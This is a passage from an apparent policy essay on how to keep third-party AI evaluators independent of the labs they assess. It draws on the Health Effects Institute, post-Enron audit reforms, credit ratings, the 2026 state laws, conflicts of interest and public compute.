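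Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. An expert panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which could examine the data without making it public. The team checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It got 28% instead of 26% for the Harvard study and 18% instead of 17% for the American Cancer Society study, according to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000).

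Krewski's team then tested whether the result held up when it added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity. Most made little difference. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened but remained when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, for similarities between neighbouring cities or, in the Six Cities data, for the fall in pollution over time.

The reanalysis is good evidence that an institute can take an industry's money and still confirm findings the industry would dislike. But the EPA, which provided the other half of the money, had based a regulation on those findings, so each sponsor had a reason to object if the other interfered. A similar fund supported only by AI labs and chip makers would lack this protection. In 1988 three tobacco companies set up a nonprofit centre to study indoor air, and it paid for research on other causes of lung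 cancer, such as diet.

The Health Effects Institute was also slow. When US government auditors reviewed it in 1986, six years after its founding, it had completed only four projects and had 49 under way, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. The reanalysis took about two years, and an AI lab might replace its best model several times in that period. Most of the evidence about the institute's independence comes from the institute itself.

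### Auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after using misleading accounts to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the company and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position could lose a great deal of consulting income by being strict.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their own auditors, but auditors can no longer sell them many kinds of consulting. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, although the audit firm can stay. A member of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. Independent directors now hire the auditor, which managers often did before.

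The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies that sell shares to the public must pay fees to support the board, which can take legal action if they refuse, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

It is hard to say how much the reforms improved audits, because there were no comparable inspections before them. The board estimated that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so this figure overstates the failure rate for audits in general. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct. But the figure suggests that inspections are still needed after two decades of rules on consulting, rotation and cooling-off periods.

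In AI, a ban on consulting might immediately force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and running a joint business group with it. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule that would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, if one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to a US commission of inquiry.

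The payment system was only one cause of the bad ratings. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But banks had no reason to hire an agency with a more pessimistic model. Even if every analyst had been honest, the agencies with the most optimistic models would have won the most business, much as sponsored methods spread in Holman and Bruner's model.

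In 2010 Congress ordered regulators to study a system in which an independent board would assign credit rating agencies to securities. Regulators never adopted such a system, and issuers still usually choose and pay the agencies, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The closest evidence is the Gujarat experiment, in which randomly assigning auditors, paying them from a central pool and rechecking their work prevented most false reports.

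### Two proposals for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits that would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The fourth, which isn't yet feasible, would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

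Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and an auditing job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a lab to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body modelled on the accounting board would check the auditors' work. The lab could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. The lab's board and executives would see the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public could get a summary or redacted version.

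Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't settle who should pay. Until someone develops such a model, labs will presumably keep paying for many of their own audits.

One partial remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. An AI auditor that earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 would get 16.7% from each, which is above that threshold. Donations or work for smaller companies could bring each share below 15%, but a strict limit might favour large consulting firms, which have many other clients.

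Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Labs still choose their evaluators, but if every competent evaluator insists on the same conditions, a lab gains less by looking for a more lenient one.

Kalkar and colleagues' more radical proposal, in a November 2026 paper, is that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan listing the tests they would run and the evidence they needed. A company could object to an evaluator only because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would pay for each completed stage of work, so an evaluator couldn't earn more by finding more or fewer faults.

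Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work. If a company refused to provide evidence, an arbitrator could order it to. An evaluator could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report. The relevant regulator or court would also get it if the company had to correct something. Insurers, businesses that use the system and bodies that settle disputes would get the findings relevant to them. The public would get only a short statement of what the evaluator had tested, the result and its limitations, plus general findings from many evaluations. METR already publishes long reports on its work with labs. If the new arrangement replaced those reports,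 the public might get more independent conclusions but less of the reasoning behind them.

Evaluators have a financial interest in these proposals. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organisations could gain business from compulsory audits. Accreditation could also protect existing evaluators from new competitors. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine everyday business uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which would create far more work for organisations like their own. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but lawmakers should also hear from people who wouldn't be paid to carry them out.

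### New laws and the White House accord

Kalkar and colleagues list several American laws passed in 2026 that deal with independent evaluation. California's law followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, including third-party evaluations and legal protection for the evaluators.

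| Measure | What it requires | Role of the state | Independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Yearly audits of large AI developers for catastrophic risk, from 2028 | No body named to approve auditors | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | No evaluations | An agency approves evaluators that apply | Evaluators must demonstrate independence |
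| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors must register by 2029 | An agency keeps the register | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| White House accord (September 2026) | A voluntary promise by companies to use outside auditors and internal controls | No power to enforce it | Companies still arrange their own audits |

Illinois has the strongest of these measures because audits will be mandatory for large developers. But if no public body assigns auditors, developers will probably choose and pay their own. The requirement of financial independence would then need careful interpretation, since an auditor that depends on a developer's fees is not financially independent in the ordinary sense.

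California's SB 813 checks evaluators but doesn't require labs to use an approved one, or any at all. Approval might still matter if customers, insurers or courts began to expect it. Connecticut has gone further in this direction with a pilot scheme of up to five approved evaluators. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives companies a reason to seek an evaluation, but also to look for an easy one.

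The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. The White House accord requires much less. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as self-regulation and think it could devalue independent evaluation. The accord may still help if companies accept audits they would otherwise have refused, but they can change their minds without breaking the law.

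Kalkar and colleagues' survey of these measures doesn't mention any right for evaluators to publish their findings. Without such a right, labs and evaluators would have to negotiate publication in each contract, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

### Suppliers and investors

These rules mostly concern an evaluator's ties to the company under evaluation. Illinois requires evaluators to be financially independent of AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators step aside if they or close relatives directly own shares in the company they would evaluate. An evaluator who gets compute from Nvidia, or owns its shares, might satisfy both rules while evaluating a lab that Nvidia partly owns and supplies.

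The White House accord that Nvidia signed commits it to controls and audits of its own but doesn't stop it from funding or owning an organization that evaluates another company. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal comes closest to covering suppliers. Under it, companies that provide AI infrastructure could give technical advice on a request for bids but couldn't vote on the winner.

Extending the rules to every indirect tie would be excessive. If Nvidia is worth $4 trillion, its $30 billion investment in OpenAI is 0.75% of its value, so an evaluator with $100,000 of Nvidia shares indirectly holds only about $750 of OpenAI. Nvidia's chip business matters much more. If a report led governments to limit the size of training runs and Nvidia's shares fell by 5%, the same evaluator would lose $5,000.

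A sensible conflict-of-interest rule would depend on what the researcher is studying. Nvidia shares may be a minor conflict for someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but a serious one for someone advising on limits to compute. Compute grants need more attention than small shareholdings, because losing a grant could end an evaluator's research. A rule could require evaluators to declare any money or compute they receive from the lab they evaluate or from its main suppliers and investors, and any shares they hold in these companies. An independent body could then decide which ties should disqualify an evaluator.

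### Disclosure in papers and rankings

Scientific publishers have required some disclosure for years. NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to declare financial and material support for their work and related interests such as jobs and shares. The statement appears in the final paper but not in the anonymous version that reviewers read. The omission protects authors from prejudice, but it also prevents reviewers from considering a tie when they judge whether a paper's tests of its sponsor's product were fair.

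Medical journals commonly ask about relationships during the previous three years. The Health Effects Institute also asks the researchers it funds to report relationships that could merely appear to influence their work. A standard this broad would cover a professor who worked part-time for a chip maker, even if the professor's paper had no sponsor.

Disclosure rules depend on authors following them and on someone checking that they do, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media papers. Many AI safety findings appear only in preprints or on company websites, where no editor asks authors to declare conflicts of interest.

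Public rankings of AI models raise similar problems. Bansal and Maini (2025) report in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale AI ranks models and also sells training data, and that its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, which gave it a stake in a company that ranks its competitors. Bansal and Maini propose that companies that rank models publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" describing their conflicts of interest.

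Bansal and Maini also tested whether a company in this position could be biased without cheating. They used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to represent two data companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the copies' responses to 805 new questions.

GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose that copy 39% of the time. Neither judge had seen the test questions in advance or had a financial stake in the result. The judges seem to have favoured responses that resembled their own. The experiment used AI models in place of human experts, so it can't show how large the effect is at a real company.

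A disclosure statement would warn readers about this bias but wouldn't remove it. The experiments with coin jars suggest that readers might not know how much to discount the ranking. A judge with no connection to either set of training data would address the cause. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it takes little effort and lets others find the rankings that most need checking.

### Public compute

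Governments can reduce researchers' dependence on company gifts by providing compute. The roughly 5,000 Nvidia chips in Bristol's Isambard supercomputer could supply nearly 44 million GPU-hours a year if they ran nonstop. That is about twice the 20 million GPU-hours that Nvidia's UK safety grant would buy at $2.50 an hour. However, the chips differ, and researchers in many other fields also use Isambard.

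The difference is larger in the United States. One system planned for the country's national laboratories will have 100,000 Nvidia processors. Renting that many at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $2.2 billion a year, compared with the $200 million a year that Nvidia has pledged to American science. Governments already buy enough hardware to replace the companies' gifts to safety researchers, but mostly for other purposes. Reserving half of Isambard would roughly match Nvidia's UK grant, but it would halve what everyone else can use.

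The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the US programme for academic AI researchers, is much closer to what safety researchers need. But its pilot has also relied on companies, including Nvidia, which made a contribution worth $30 million at the start. A researcher can therefore receive a company's gift through a public programme.

If a public panel decides who gets donated compute, the donor can't reward friendly researchers or threaten to cut off a critic. The donor can still refuse to renew the whole gift, which is why it is so useful that half of the Health Effects Institute's funding is public.

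Buying chips is safer still, because a chip maker that dislikes a paper can't take back a machine the government has paid for. Researchers who use public compute depend on governments, though, and ministers who want a thriving AI industry may prefer some findings to others. Public compute also doesn't give researchers access to private models. A researcher with full use of the Isambard supercomputer would still need Anthropic's permission to inspect Claude's inner workings.

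### The shortage of qualified people

The main objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can test the most advanced AI models, many of whom learned how at AI labs. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked for a lab, owned its shares or accepted free compute could leave evaluations to people who don't know where to look for problems.

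A biased expert can serve the public better than a less biased outsider who finds fewer faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a former lab employee finds 80% of serious faults but plays down 30% of those out of sympathy for the lab. She fully reports 56% of all serious faults (0.8 × 0.7). An outsider who finds 50% and fully reports 95% of those would report about 48% of the total.

A former employee and an outsider could also work together. If the former employee looks for faults and the outsider decides what to report, they could report 76% of the faults (0.8 × 0.95). This assumes that the former employee passes on everything she finds, which is more likely if she has to record her tests and a second team can repeat some of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise, which would make such teams possible. The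 outsider must have real authority over the conclusions and know enough to recognise when the former employee is making excuses.

Many conflicts are temporary or apply only to certain jobs. A former OpenAI employee could evaluate Anthropic while waiting to become eligible to evaluate OpenAI, although she might judge a former rival too harshly. Evaluators can sell shares in listed companies, but shares in private labs are harder to sell, so a strict rule might exclude people who would sell if they could. Anthropic's planned share sale could eventually make selling easier for its former staff.

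Long cooling-off periods would discourage some good engineers from becoming evaluators, particularly if they had to wait a year or more before returning to a lab, where they would probably earn much more. Their evaluation organization could pay them during the wait, but that would be expensive for a small nonprofit. A shorter period for junior staff than for the people who write the conclusions would reduce the cost.

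Few people have access to AI labs' models and records. Labs decide who gets it, so an evaluator currently needs their goodwill as well as technical skill. A law giving approved evaluators a right to the evidence they need would let them work without that goodwill. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives qualified researchers a legal route to data from large online platforms. Platforms can ask to change a request, but they have to propose another way of providing what the researchers need.

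Training new evaluators would take longer. Kalkar and colleagues want recognised qualifications and practical skills tests, some hidden among evaluators' ordinary assignments. They also recommend phasing in the requirements because many of the necessary standards and institutions don't exist yet. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, which leaves little time to train people who haven't already worked for an AI lab.
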